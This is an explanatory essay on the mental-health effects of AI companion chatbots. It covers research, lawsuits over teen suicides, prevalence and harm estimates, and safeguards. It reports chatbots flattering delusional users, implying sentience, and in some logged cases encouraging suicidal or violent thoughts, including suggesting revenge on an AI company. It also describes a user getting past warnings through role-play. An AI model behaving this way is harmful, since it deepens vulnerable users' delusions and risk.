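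In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched Reddit users who engaged with companion chatbots to similar people who didn't, then compared how each group's language changed. Companion users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, which might mean they had become more open about their feelings. They also wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

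Both this finding and the students' accounts could be accurate, though they seem to conflict. If people start using a chatbot when their lives get worse, their language will become more negative even if the chatbot helps. Matching people on their past posts can't rule this out, because they may not mention a diagnosis or a divorce until later. People who join a forum about AI companions also have a new place to discuss loneliness, so they may write about it more even if they aren't lonelier.

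A chatbot may also help one part of a person's life and harm another. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports research that links companions to better mental health and worse relationships with other people. For teenagers, helpful use can become harmful. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, found that teenagers on a Character.AI forum often began using chatbots for support or creative play, and that some went on to lose sleep, fall behind at school or neglect people close to them. Many who stopped did so when they recognised the harm.

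To test the benefit fairly, researchers would need to follow people from before they started using the app, include those who stopped, and ask about their friendships as well as their mood. To study the effect on suicidal thoughts, they could offer a carefully supervised chatbot to randomly chosen people waiting for therapy, while everyone in the study kept access to ordinary crisis care. This would test whether the chatbot adds to human help, but not what happens to someone who has only the chatbot.

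## Suicides, delusions and the lawsuits over them

People who died or became delusional after long conversations with a chatbot rarely appear in research trials or surveys, and most of the evidence about them comes from lawsuits and from chat logs that users or their families have shared. The cause of the harm is often unclear. Someone who depends on a chatbot might stop confiding in people who could help. But a chatbot can also answer a suicidal message badly, or agree with a false belief, when the user has no bond with it, and some users were ill before they started using one. Making chatbots less warm would help with dependence but might do nothing for the other problems.

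### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. She also sued the company's two founders, as well as Google and its parent company. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to a character on the app and increasingly isolated. She also alleged that in their last conversations he expressed suicidal thoughts and the character asked him to come home to it.

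The defendants' main arguments at that stage were about the law rather than what had happened to Sewell. They argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all the claims and that the app was not legally a product, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by an app maker. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas it expressed. Because she was ruling on a request to dismiss the case, she assumed the allegations were true and asked whether the law would then offer a remedy. She did not find that the app had harmed anyone.

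The two sides told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle. On 15 October the plaintiffs dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means they can't bring it again. Three other family suits against the company ended the same way that month. The terms of the Garcia settlement are not on the court's public record. The settlement is not an admission that the app caused Sewell's death, since companies also settle for other reasons, such as avoiding the cost of a trial.

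Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days before the dismissal. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had significant revenue problems as well as lawsuits. The bankruptcy is therefore not evidence of how strong the families' cases were.

Emotional dependence is more central to this case than to most of the others. If Garcia's account is right, Sewell's attachment to the chatbot came first and shaped everything that followed. But her account also includes a dangerous reply to a suicidal child, and a chatbot could give such a reply to a new user with no attachment to it. The case will not go to trial, where experts might have separated the effects of the attachment and the reply by going through the conversations and Sewell's medical history.

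### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the complaint alleges ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place". His parents also allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they argue that OpenAI automatically blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

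OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it cited his statements to the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It argues that he got around warnings by pretending he was creating a character, and that he found information about suicide elsewhere. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

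The evidence from both sides is inconclusive. A hundred referrals show that ChatGPT often responded to the danger, but a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give harmful information in the next. His years of suicidal thoughts show that he was already at risk, but bad replies are most dangerous to people at risk. A few terrible exchanges don't show what the rest of the conversations were like.

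The chatbot's replies in a crisis seem to matter more here than dependence. Information about suicide methods would be dangerous even to a user with no attachment to ChatGPT. On the day the Raines sued, RAND Corporation researchers published a study that found ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude inconsistent in answering less extreme questions about suicide that could still lead to harm, Fortune (2025) reported. The inconsistency appeared in answers to test questions, without any long relationship between chatbot and user.

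Dependence could still have played a part if Adam talked to ChatGPT when he would otherwise have told his parents. OpenAI disputes this too, saying in its filing that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that, by his own account, they didn't respond.

The case remains open. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped it with other suits against OpenAI so they could share evidence and rulings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12. Of the eight cases in the original request, five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability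 cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December. Moen found that, as of late October, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. The suits may produce internal documents that show what OpenAI intended. But a state could win by proving that the company misled its customers, so a victory might not establish whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

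### Nineteen users who came to harm

Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote and when, so they are better evidence than a summary by either side's lawyers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. All 19 users showed signs of delusion, which psychiatrists define as a belief that doesn't change in the face of conflicting evidence. The Stanford-led team prefers the term "AI delusions" to "AI psychosis" because it is broader and names a symptom, not a diagnosis. In psychosis, delusions occur alongside other problems, such as hallucinations and disorganised thought.

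About half of the logs involved invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The team used a language model to check each message for 28 features, such as whether the chatbot claimed to have feelings. The model's labels matched the researchers' own in 78% of a test sample. Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and rejected 12 of the 81 suicidal flags and 51 of the 133 violent ones. The unchecked labels are therefore best treated as approximate.

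For the messages that passed this check, the team looked at whether the chatbot responded in each of these ways within the next few messages:

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or assisted it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about the last figure and in one place gives it as 17%. Even the lower figure is alarming, although a few users may account for many of the messages. When one user threatened to kill people at an AI company for destroying his AI girlfriend, the chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

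More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, though one of those signs was summarising what the user had just said, which good listeners also do. But in over a third of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance. Such praise encourages a person who believes he has overturned physics, when he needs someone to check his equations.

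Every user expressed friendship or love for the chatbot. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in one of its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance may have kept people talking, or that people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to become romantic.

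The researchers chose these 19 people because they had been harmed. They recruited people who said a chatbot had hurt them, obtained other logs through a support group called the Human Line Project, and left out logs with no evidence of delusion. One clear case in a sample like this is enough to prove that a chatbot can encourage a violent user. The sample can also suggest which warning signs to look for.

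The study of 19 users can't show how often delusional spirals happen, or which features of the conversations caused them. All 19 users were fond of their chatbots, but if nearly all heavy users who come to no harm are fond of theirs too, fondness does little to explain the delusions. To find out, researchers would need logs from people who talked to the same models for as long and stayed well.

Different things seem to have gone wrong for different people in the logs. Some users thought their chatbot was a conscious partner that a company might erase. Their bond with it was part of the delusion, and it is hard to imagine one without the other. Others thought they had made a scientific breakthrough, and flattery is the more obvious cause. They were also attached to the chatbot, but a stranger's praise could have fed the same belief.

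### How a false belief could grow

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), a group including psychiatrists at Oxford, proposed that these spirals result from a process they call "bidirectional belief amplification". The title refers to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when he walked into the room. The chatbot, trained partly on what people like to hear, replies that he is right to trust his instincts. He takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and writes back, with more certainty, that they are planning to get him sacked. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, which now includes the plot stated as fact, so its next reply may go further than the last. A friend might say that the colleagues were probably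 discussing a birthday present, but if the man has stopped seeing friends, nobody challenges his belief.

Two of the researchers had seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at UK clinics. To test whether a model would behave this way, the team had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play users with varying degrees of paranoia and another play the chatbot. In 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, greater paranoia in the simulated user made the chatbot more paranoid, and vice versa. This is good evidence that the model adapts to what it reads, but poor evidence about people, since a model also played the user. The researchers had also told the chatbot which of six manners to adopt, some designed to reinforce paranoia.

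The loop can occur without emotional dependence. The man with the suspicious colleagues might regard the chatbot as just a clever machine. In one study that Dohnány and colleagues cite, seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in people's beliefs better than seeing it as conscious did, although the task involved only general knowledge. Dependence could make the loop worse, because someone who trusts a chatbot as a friend may question it less and spend less time with people who would disagree.

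*Technological folie à deux* is a misleading name. In classic folie à deux, a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to someone who is otherwise well. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that applying the term to chatbots means attributing an illness to a program. That criticism applies more to the name than to the proposed mechanism, since the Oxford team says it makes no strong claim that a chatbot really believes anything.

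The role of existing illness is harder to settle. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) states that many people in the reported cases already had mental health conditions, but *Rethinking AI Psychosis* points out that nobody knows what most of them were suffering from. Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little and talk a great deal, and a chatbot is available at any hour. The family might then blame the chatbot for an episode that had already begun.

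But a chatbot could still have contributed to the harm when the person was already ill. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so an agreeable reply could do more damage to them than to most users. One federal lawsuit accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT in a way that deluded a mentally unwell man into violence. A judge has allowed it to proceed alongside a related state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The judge was deciding whether two courts could hear similar claims at once, and didn't address what caused the deaths.

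If sycophancy drives the loop, delusional conversations should become rarer or shorter when a company makes its model less agreeable. OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to the less validating GPT-5 was a chance to test this. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusions in their participants' chats with GPT-5 too, but had too little data to compare the two models.

### Why a count of deaths is not enough

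A list of people who used ChatGPT and then died by suicide can't show on its own that ChatGPT made suicide more likely. In 2025 it had about 700 million weekly users. If they died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the worldwide average, there would be 70,000 deaths among them every year even if the chatbot had no effect:

700,000,000 × (10 ÷ 100,000) = 70,000

Many of those people would have mentioned their thoughts to the chatbot, since OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. A few dozen reported cases therefore don't show whether a chatbot causes deaths, prevents them or does neither.

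To tell these apart, researchers need to know how often similar people die by suicide without the chatbot, or with a safer version of it. Finding similar people is difficult, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are in crisis. Their suicide rate would then be higher than other people's even if the chatbot helped them.

The lack of a comparison rate doesn't show that chatbots are safe. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 700 more or fewer people would die each year, and nobody would notice the change in national statistics. Lawsuits can reveal deaths that chatbots may have caused, but not deaths they prevented. They also miss deaths where nobody looked at the chats. One couple discovered their daughter's long conversations with ChatGPT five months after she died.

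A court can still decide an individual case without knowing the overall rate. Jurors can read what a chatbot wrote to one person, hear from doctors and relatives, and judge whether its replies contributed to that person's death. A finding that they did wouldn't show whether the chatbot raises or lowers deaths overall.

OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could measure the overall effect. It could introduce a new safeguard for suicidal conversations to a randomly chosen half of users first and compare suicides in the two groups, if privacy law allowed it to link accounts to death records. At a rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, it would need to follow about 15 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall. No university could run a trial that size, but it would need only about 4% of ChatGPT's 2025 users. A study limited to people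 who had already mentioned suicide would need far fewer participants, because more of them would be at risk. Moore and colleagues more modestly ask companies to share anonymised records of serious incidents and borderline cases with independent researchers. These records alone wouldn't provide a comparison rate, but researchers would no longer have to rely on the cases that reach a newspaper or a court.

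## How common reliance is and how much harm it adds up to

Between a tenth and half of adults have used chatbots for emotional support, depending on the survey. The estimates differ mostly because researchers defined support differently and surveyed different groups. Far fewer people show signs of dependence, and any estimate of the total harm depends heavily on how many do.

### Any use, regular use and dependence

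Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About half of adults never use a chatbot, so this is roughly one chatbot user in five. Only 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among all adults under 30, one in five said they used chatbots for emotional support, twice the overall rate (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

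Other American figures are much higher. In May 2026 a poll by Elon University and The Washington Post found that 27% of adults took personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, a category that included looking for entertainment, Newsday reported. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a survey of 507 adults for George Mason University, in which 53.6% used chatbots to help with stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that about half of adults don't use chatbots, so the smaller survey probably included an unusually high share of chatbot users. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* lists estimates of 24% for the United States, 28% for Australia and 37% for the United Kingdom, from surveys that used different methods.

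Few surveys distinguish people who have used AI for emotional purposes once from people who do it regularly. The UK AI Security Institute found that 33% of 2,028 British participants had done so in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users therefore do it less than once a week, and the weekly and daily figures are better measures of reliance. The participants appear to be the same 2,028 people who took part in Kirk and colleagues' main trial, so the survey and the trial should count as one source. The institute describes the sample as representative of the census, but people who sign up to talk to a chatbot for a month may be keener on AI than the general population.

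The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports a second British figure, but it measures something different and so doesn't confirm the first. In a December 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 31% of regular users of language models said they turned to them for personal and emotional support. The share of all adults must be lower, and the 31% includes people who only wanted help with a decision.

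People in distress are more likely to seek this kind of help. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Both figures again cover only adults who use generative AI.

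Companies usually report the share of conversations that are emotional, which is lower than the share of people who have them. A woman who asks a chatbot for forty recipes and once asks how to make peace with her mother counts as an emotional user in a survey, but only one of her 41 conversations is emotional. In 2025 Anthropic looked for "affective" conversations with Claude, in which people sought things like counselling, companionship or relationship advice. These made up 2.9% of the 4.5 million conversations it analysed, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%, according to ForkLog.

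More recently, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of conversations from March and April 2026, people asked what they should do in their own lives. This category includes questions about careers and money, so the higher figure doesn't mean that emotional use has doubled. Only 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of all conversations, concerned relationships. OpenAI's figures are better evidence of growth. The company told the Post that casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection together made up 9% of ChatGPT messages in June 2026, more than double their share in August 2024, though casual chat may account for most of that.

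### OpenAI's estimates of attachment and psychosis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Another 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% explicitly indicated that they might be planning or intending suicide. The number of people these percentages represent depends on how many users ChatGPT had:

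| Weekly users | Heightened attachment (0.15%) | Psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 1,050,000 | 490,000 |
| 800 million | 1,200,000 | 560,000 |
| 1.2 billion | 1,800,000 | 840,000 |

Many articles use a figure of 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, which dates from earlier in 2025. The number had passed 800 million by the time the estimates came out, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for September 2026. The bottom row of the table assumes that the 2025 percentages still hold, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. OpenAI has replaced its models since then, and it warned at the time that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods and users changed.

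The estimate of 490,000 people is for psychosis or mania, but some articles report it as the number emotionally attached to ChatGPT, which is more than twice as large. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental* mistakenly adds the groups together to get nearly three million people, though OpenAI says that some users belong to more than one group. With 800 million users, the true total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all.

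A weekly percentage doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly figure would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of attachment every week, but 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if each person showed them for only one week. The weekly percentage also doesn't show how many people are dependent, because it includes false alarms and misses anyone whose messages don't reveal their dependence.

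Other signs of trouble are more common, partly because they are less severe. In the follow-up by Suh and colleagues, seven of 114 people (6%) scored above the midpoint of a scale of problematic use. In the Elon University poll, 15% of regular emotional and social users said that chatbots made them feel less in touch with reality. That is worrying, though it could describe anything from a delusion to an evening absorbed in a fantasy story. *Who's in Charge?* found severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude, but a bereaved man who has just lost his job, for example, is vulnerable even if the chatbot does him no harm. The paper found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

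### A rough estimate of the harm

Health economists add up different harms by counting healthy years lost. They give each condition a severity between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as death, and multiply the severity by how many years the condition lasts. The Global Burden of Disease project rates mild depression at about 0.15 and moderate depression at about 0.4, so a year of mild depression counts as about 0.15 of a healthy year lost.

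The same method can give a rough idea of the harm from emotional dependence. For a country with 100 million adults whose habits resemble those of Americans, the net loss in a year is:

(dependent people × share of their trouble that chatbots cause × severity × 1 year) − benefits to users

The duration is one year because the count includes everyone who is dependent at any one time. If one person recovers in March and another becomes dependent that month, the count doesn't change.

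| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent people at any one time | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| Share of their trouble that chatbots cause | 10% | 50% |
| Severity | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| **Healthy years lost** | **300** | **60,000** |
| People who benefit | 5 million | 5 million |
| Benefit to each, in days of mild depression avoided | 5 | 0.5 |
| **Healthy years gained** | **10,000** | **1,000** |
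| **Net result** | **9,700 gained** | **59,000 lost** |

The numbers of people are partly based on data. The low count is 0.15%, OpenAI's figure, of an assumed 40 million weekly chatbot users. That assumption fits Pew's finding that about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily and another quarter use them less often. The high count is 6%, from Suh and colleagues, of the 10 million adults who use chatbots for emotional support. That 6% comes from seven people, none of whom was clinically examined, so the true number could lie outside the range. The estimate that 5 million people benefit is half of those 10 million, because half of the regular users in the Elon University poll said that talking to AI made them feel better when they were stressed.

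The other inputs are assumptions. It is particularly hard to estimate how much of the trouble chatbots cause. *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an American study of nearly 100,000 young adults, in which those who asked AI about their health had 52% greater odds of screening positive for anxiety. AI would account for at most about a third of the anxiety among these users if it caused the whole difference, and for none of it if anxious people simply ask more questions about their health. We can't tell from the study which is true, and it didn't examine dependence. The high case assumes a share above a third because the distress of being unable to do without a chatbot could hardly exist without the chatbot.

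The assumed severity for the average dependent person ranges from a third that of mild depression in the low case to between mild and moderate depression in the high case. A student who is restless whenever the service goes down might fall near the bottom of that range, while one who has stopped sleeping and dropped out of her course could be well above it.

Public opinion is weak evidence about the benefits. On balance, Americans think chatbots do more harm than good for people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026). But most respondents were judging the effect on other people. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people about their own lives, few said that chatbots helped or hurt their happiness or relationships. This suggests that the typical benefit and the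 typical harm are both small.

In the high case, the net loss is equivalent to chatbots causing mild depression all year in about 400,000 people, or 0.4% of adults, which would be a substantial public health problem. In the low case, chatbots do more good than harm overall, but 60,000 people are still dependent on them and most of the benefits go to other people. A net figure can therefore be a poor guide to policy. If a company could protect those 60,000 people without making its chatbot less useful to everyone else, it should, even if the net effect is already positive.

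### Which input matters most

Suppose, as a middle case, that 200,000 people are dependent, chatbots cause 20% of their trouble, the severity is 0.1, and each of the 5 million people who benefit avoids a day and a half of mild depression. The harm is then 4,000 healthy years and the benefit about 3,000, for a net loss of about 1,000. The next table shows how much each input matters by changing one at a time from its low-case value to its high-case value, holding the others at their middle-case values. A minus sign means that chatbots do more good than harm.

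| Input changed | Net loss with low-case value | Net loss with high-case value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dependent people | −1,800 | 9,000 | 10,800 |
| Benefit to each person helped | −6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Share that chatbots cause | −1,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Severity | −1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |

The total depends most on the number of dependent people. That number is also one of the easier inputs to improve, because researchers could ask a large representative sample about failed attempts to cut down, distress when they can't use a chatbot, and neglected responsibilities. A better count would not settle whether there is a net loss, because changing any one of the four inputs can turn the loss into a gain, and if chatbots cause none of the trouble, the number of dependent people does not affect the total.

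The calculation also treats everyone who isn't dependent as either better off or unaffected, which may be too generous. In the French trial, daily personal conversations with AI left people slightly lonelier and lower in mood on average. If 4% of adults talk to AI about their feelings every day, as in the British survey, and each of them loses the equivalent of five days to mild depression, the loss would be another 8,000 healthy years, twice the harm to dependent people in the middle case.

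Deaths could also change the result. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among 40 million weekly users by 1%, about 40 more people would die each year. At about 40 years lost per death, this would add about 1,600 healthy years to the loss. A 1% decrease in the rate would reduce the loss by the same amount.

### Comparison with gambling and social media

Surveys in many countries find that around 1% of adults have a gambling problem, although the figure varies with the country and the questionnaire. In a country of 100 million adults, that is about a million people, compared with 60,000 to 600,000 who depend on a chatbot in the two cases above. If each person suffered equally, dependence on chatbots would do 6% to 60% as much harm as problem gambling.

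But problem gambling probably does more harm per person than chatbot dependence. A man with a gambling problem can lose his savings and his family's home in a few months, which also hurts his wife and children. A companion app usually costs no more than a subscription. Researchers also know much more about gambling, with decades of surveys on lost control and its consequences and an agreed clinical diagnosis, so the comparison is tentative. On current evidence, chatbot dependence is probably a smaller problem than gambling in countries where gambling is widespread, but not so much smaller that it can be ignored. Chatbots are also spreading quickly. If use for emotional support doubled and the risk to each user stayed the same, the high case would be slightly above the figure for problem gambling.

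Social media may be the closer comparison, because most people use it without serious trouble and researchers have argued for years over whether a small average effect hides a large one in some users. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, similar in size to the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI assistants. The two experiments measured different outcomes, and the ChatGPT users mostly wanted practical help, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The results suggest that giving up either technology has a small effect on the average user, but the effect could be quite different for heavy users, such as a teenager who is on Character.AI until three in the morning.

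### Children and changing habits

All of these estimates leave out children. McClain, Anderson and colleagues found in a survey from autumn 2025 that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. The share seeking support is close to that of adults, but the consequences could be different. A 40-year-old who spends a winter talking mostly to Replika can usually go back to friends she already has. A 13-year-old who does the same may miss the months when his classmates were making friends, and learn less about how to settle an argument or cope with being left out. Counting only the year in which he was dependent would leave out any later harm. It would also leave out lasting benefits, for instance if a shy girl practised with a chatbot and then found it easier to talk to people for the rest of her life.

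The estimates also leave out slow changes in what people expect from one another. Nearly four in ten regular emotional and social users in the Elon University poll had told AI things they wouldn't tell other people. Some of those may be secrets they would otherwise have told no one, and telling a chatbot might be a relief. Others may be worries they would once have shared with a brother or a colleague. If confiding in friends became less common, even people who never use chatbots would have fewer friends who confided in them or expected them to confide. Even a very large trial could miss this, because the chatbot users and non-users it compares would be living among the same friends. Researchers would be more likely to detect it by comparing whole schools or towns where chatbots caught on at different times.

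## What reduces reliance and what it costs

Companies and lawmakers have tried to reduce reliance by changing how chatbots reply, interrupting long sessions, giving parents more control and blocking children's access. The evidence that these measures change chatbots is much stronger than the evidence that they change users' lives. This matters because a small harm can still deserve early effort if it is easy to reduce, and nobody can judge how easy it is without knowing what works.

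### Training chatbots to encourage human contact

A company can train its model to encourage human contact and to avoid presenting itself as all the company a user needs. OpenAI did this in an October 2025 update to GPT-5, with help from more than 170 clinicians. In one of its examples, a user prefers talking to AI over "real people", and ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to what people give, not replace it. OpenAI reported three results for emotional reliance:

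| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in everyday use that broke its rules | GPT-5 in August 2025 | About 80% fewer |
| Replies to difficult conversations, rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Replies to difficult conversations, scored automatically | GPT-5 in August 2025 | 97% acceptable, up from 50% |

All three figures describe replies, not whether users slept better, saw more of their friends or found it easier to do without ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't publish the rate before the 80% fall, so the number of bad replies prevented is unknown. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across the mental health topics they rated, so there is no settled standard for a good reply. The example reply ends by asking why talking to ChatGPT feels easier than talking to people. A therapist might ask that too, but from ChatGPT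 the question invites the user to keep chatting.

The best evidence about users comes from Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which colder versions of a chatbot caused less separation distress than warmer ones but left people's psychosocial health no better. Training a chatbot to be colder can probably weaken attachment in ordinary users. It is unknown whether this helps people who are already dependent, since few of them take part in such trials.

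Reliance also builds over weeks, which makes it hard to detect by checking one reply at a time. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it needed to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations. It later reported over 95% reliability in long test conversations about self-harm, but gave no such figure for emotional reliance. A more recent OpenAI safeguard uses "safety summaries" to recognise risks that become clear only over time, but it covers only self-harm and harm to others, so a student who confides in ChatGPT a little more each evening would not trigger it.

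A second model could monitor the conversation instead. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested this on 30 invented dialogues, ten of which showed a user forming a one-sided bond with a chatbot. Claude judged each dialogue five times after every message. When the system blocked a dialogue only if all five judgments agreed, it blocked all ten and no others. When one judgment was enough, it also blocked nine of the ten dialogues in which the chatbot was merely flattering and three of the ten ordinary ones. Claude also wrote the dialogues, which may have made them easy for it to classify. The method processes about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot.

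### Break reminders and crisis referrals

Break reminders might stop someone who has kept chatting out of habit, but someone who can't settle without the chatbot will probably dismiss them. OpenAI introduced them in August 2025, and California's SB 243, passed that year, requires companies to show one every three hours to users they know are minors, so a teenager who starts chatting at nine in the evening would get the first at midnight. OpenAI mentioned the reminders in its October announcement but gave no results for them. It could test whether they shorten sessions by switching them off for a random group of adults.

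Many laws also require chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. These reminders could help someone who is confused, but they are unlikely to weaken most bonds, because people form those bonds knowing that they are talking to a program.

Crisis referral aims to connect a suicidal user with a person who can help. New York's 2025 companion law requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. SB 243 forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. OpenAI estimates that its updates led to 65% fewer replies that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm, but it hasn't said how many users contacted a helpline or what happened to them.

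From July 2027, California companies must report each year how many referrals they issued, according to the law firm ZwillGen. That count will be hard to interpret because it could rise if detection improved, if more users were in crisis, or if one person saw the same message a hundred times. Referral also does not reduce dependence, since a user can call a helpline and return to the chatbot the next day.

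### Parental controls, age checks and bans for minors

Parental controls let a parent limit features or time. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised them within a month, along with a system that sends sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. California has gone further with SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026 and named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. From July 2027, a minor's chatbot must by default have no lasting memory, send no push notifications, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

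Unlike controls that parents have to switch on, strict defaults protect children whose parents never open the settings page. But the daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child who reaches it on ChatGPT can open Gemini. There is no evidence yet that such limits reduce dependence. Researchers could test this by comparing Californians just under and just over 18, before and after the law takes effect.

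Protections for minors work only if companies know who is a minor. Under SB 1119, a company must use age information from the user's device or app store, use another approved method, or give everyone the protections meant for children. New York's 2026 law requires companies to offer a choice of methods, at least one of which avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. A company can accept a user's stated age without checking it only if the user claims to be a minor.

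If an age check wrongly classed 2% of 40 million adult users as children, 800,000 people would have to prove their age or accept a restricted chatbot. To prove it, they might have to give a document or a face scan to a company that already holds their private conversations. New York reduces the privacy risk by requiring companies to delete age data immediately, with exceptions for legal compliance, but someone could still intercept the data before it is deleted.

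The most drastic measure is to close open-ended companion chat to minors, as Character.AI did in November 2025. A ban can end a teenager's use of one app if the age check works, but the teenager may switch to another. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), concludes that separating companion chatbots from general-purpose ones makes little sense for policy, because people can form bonds with both. Closing only the apps sold as companions would therefore leave much of the problem unaddressed.

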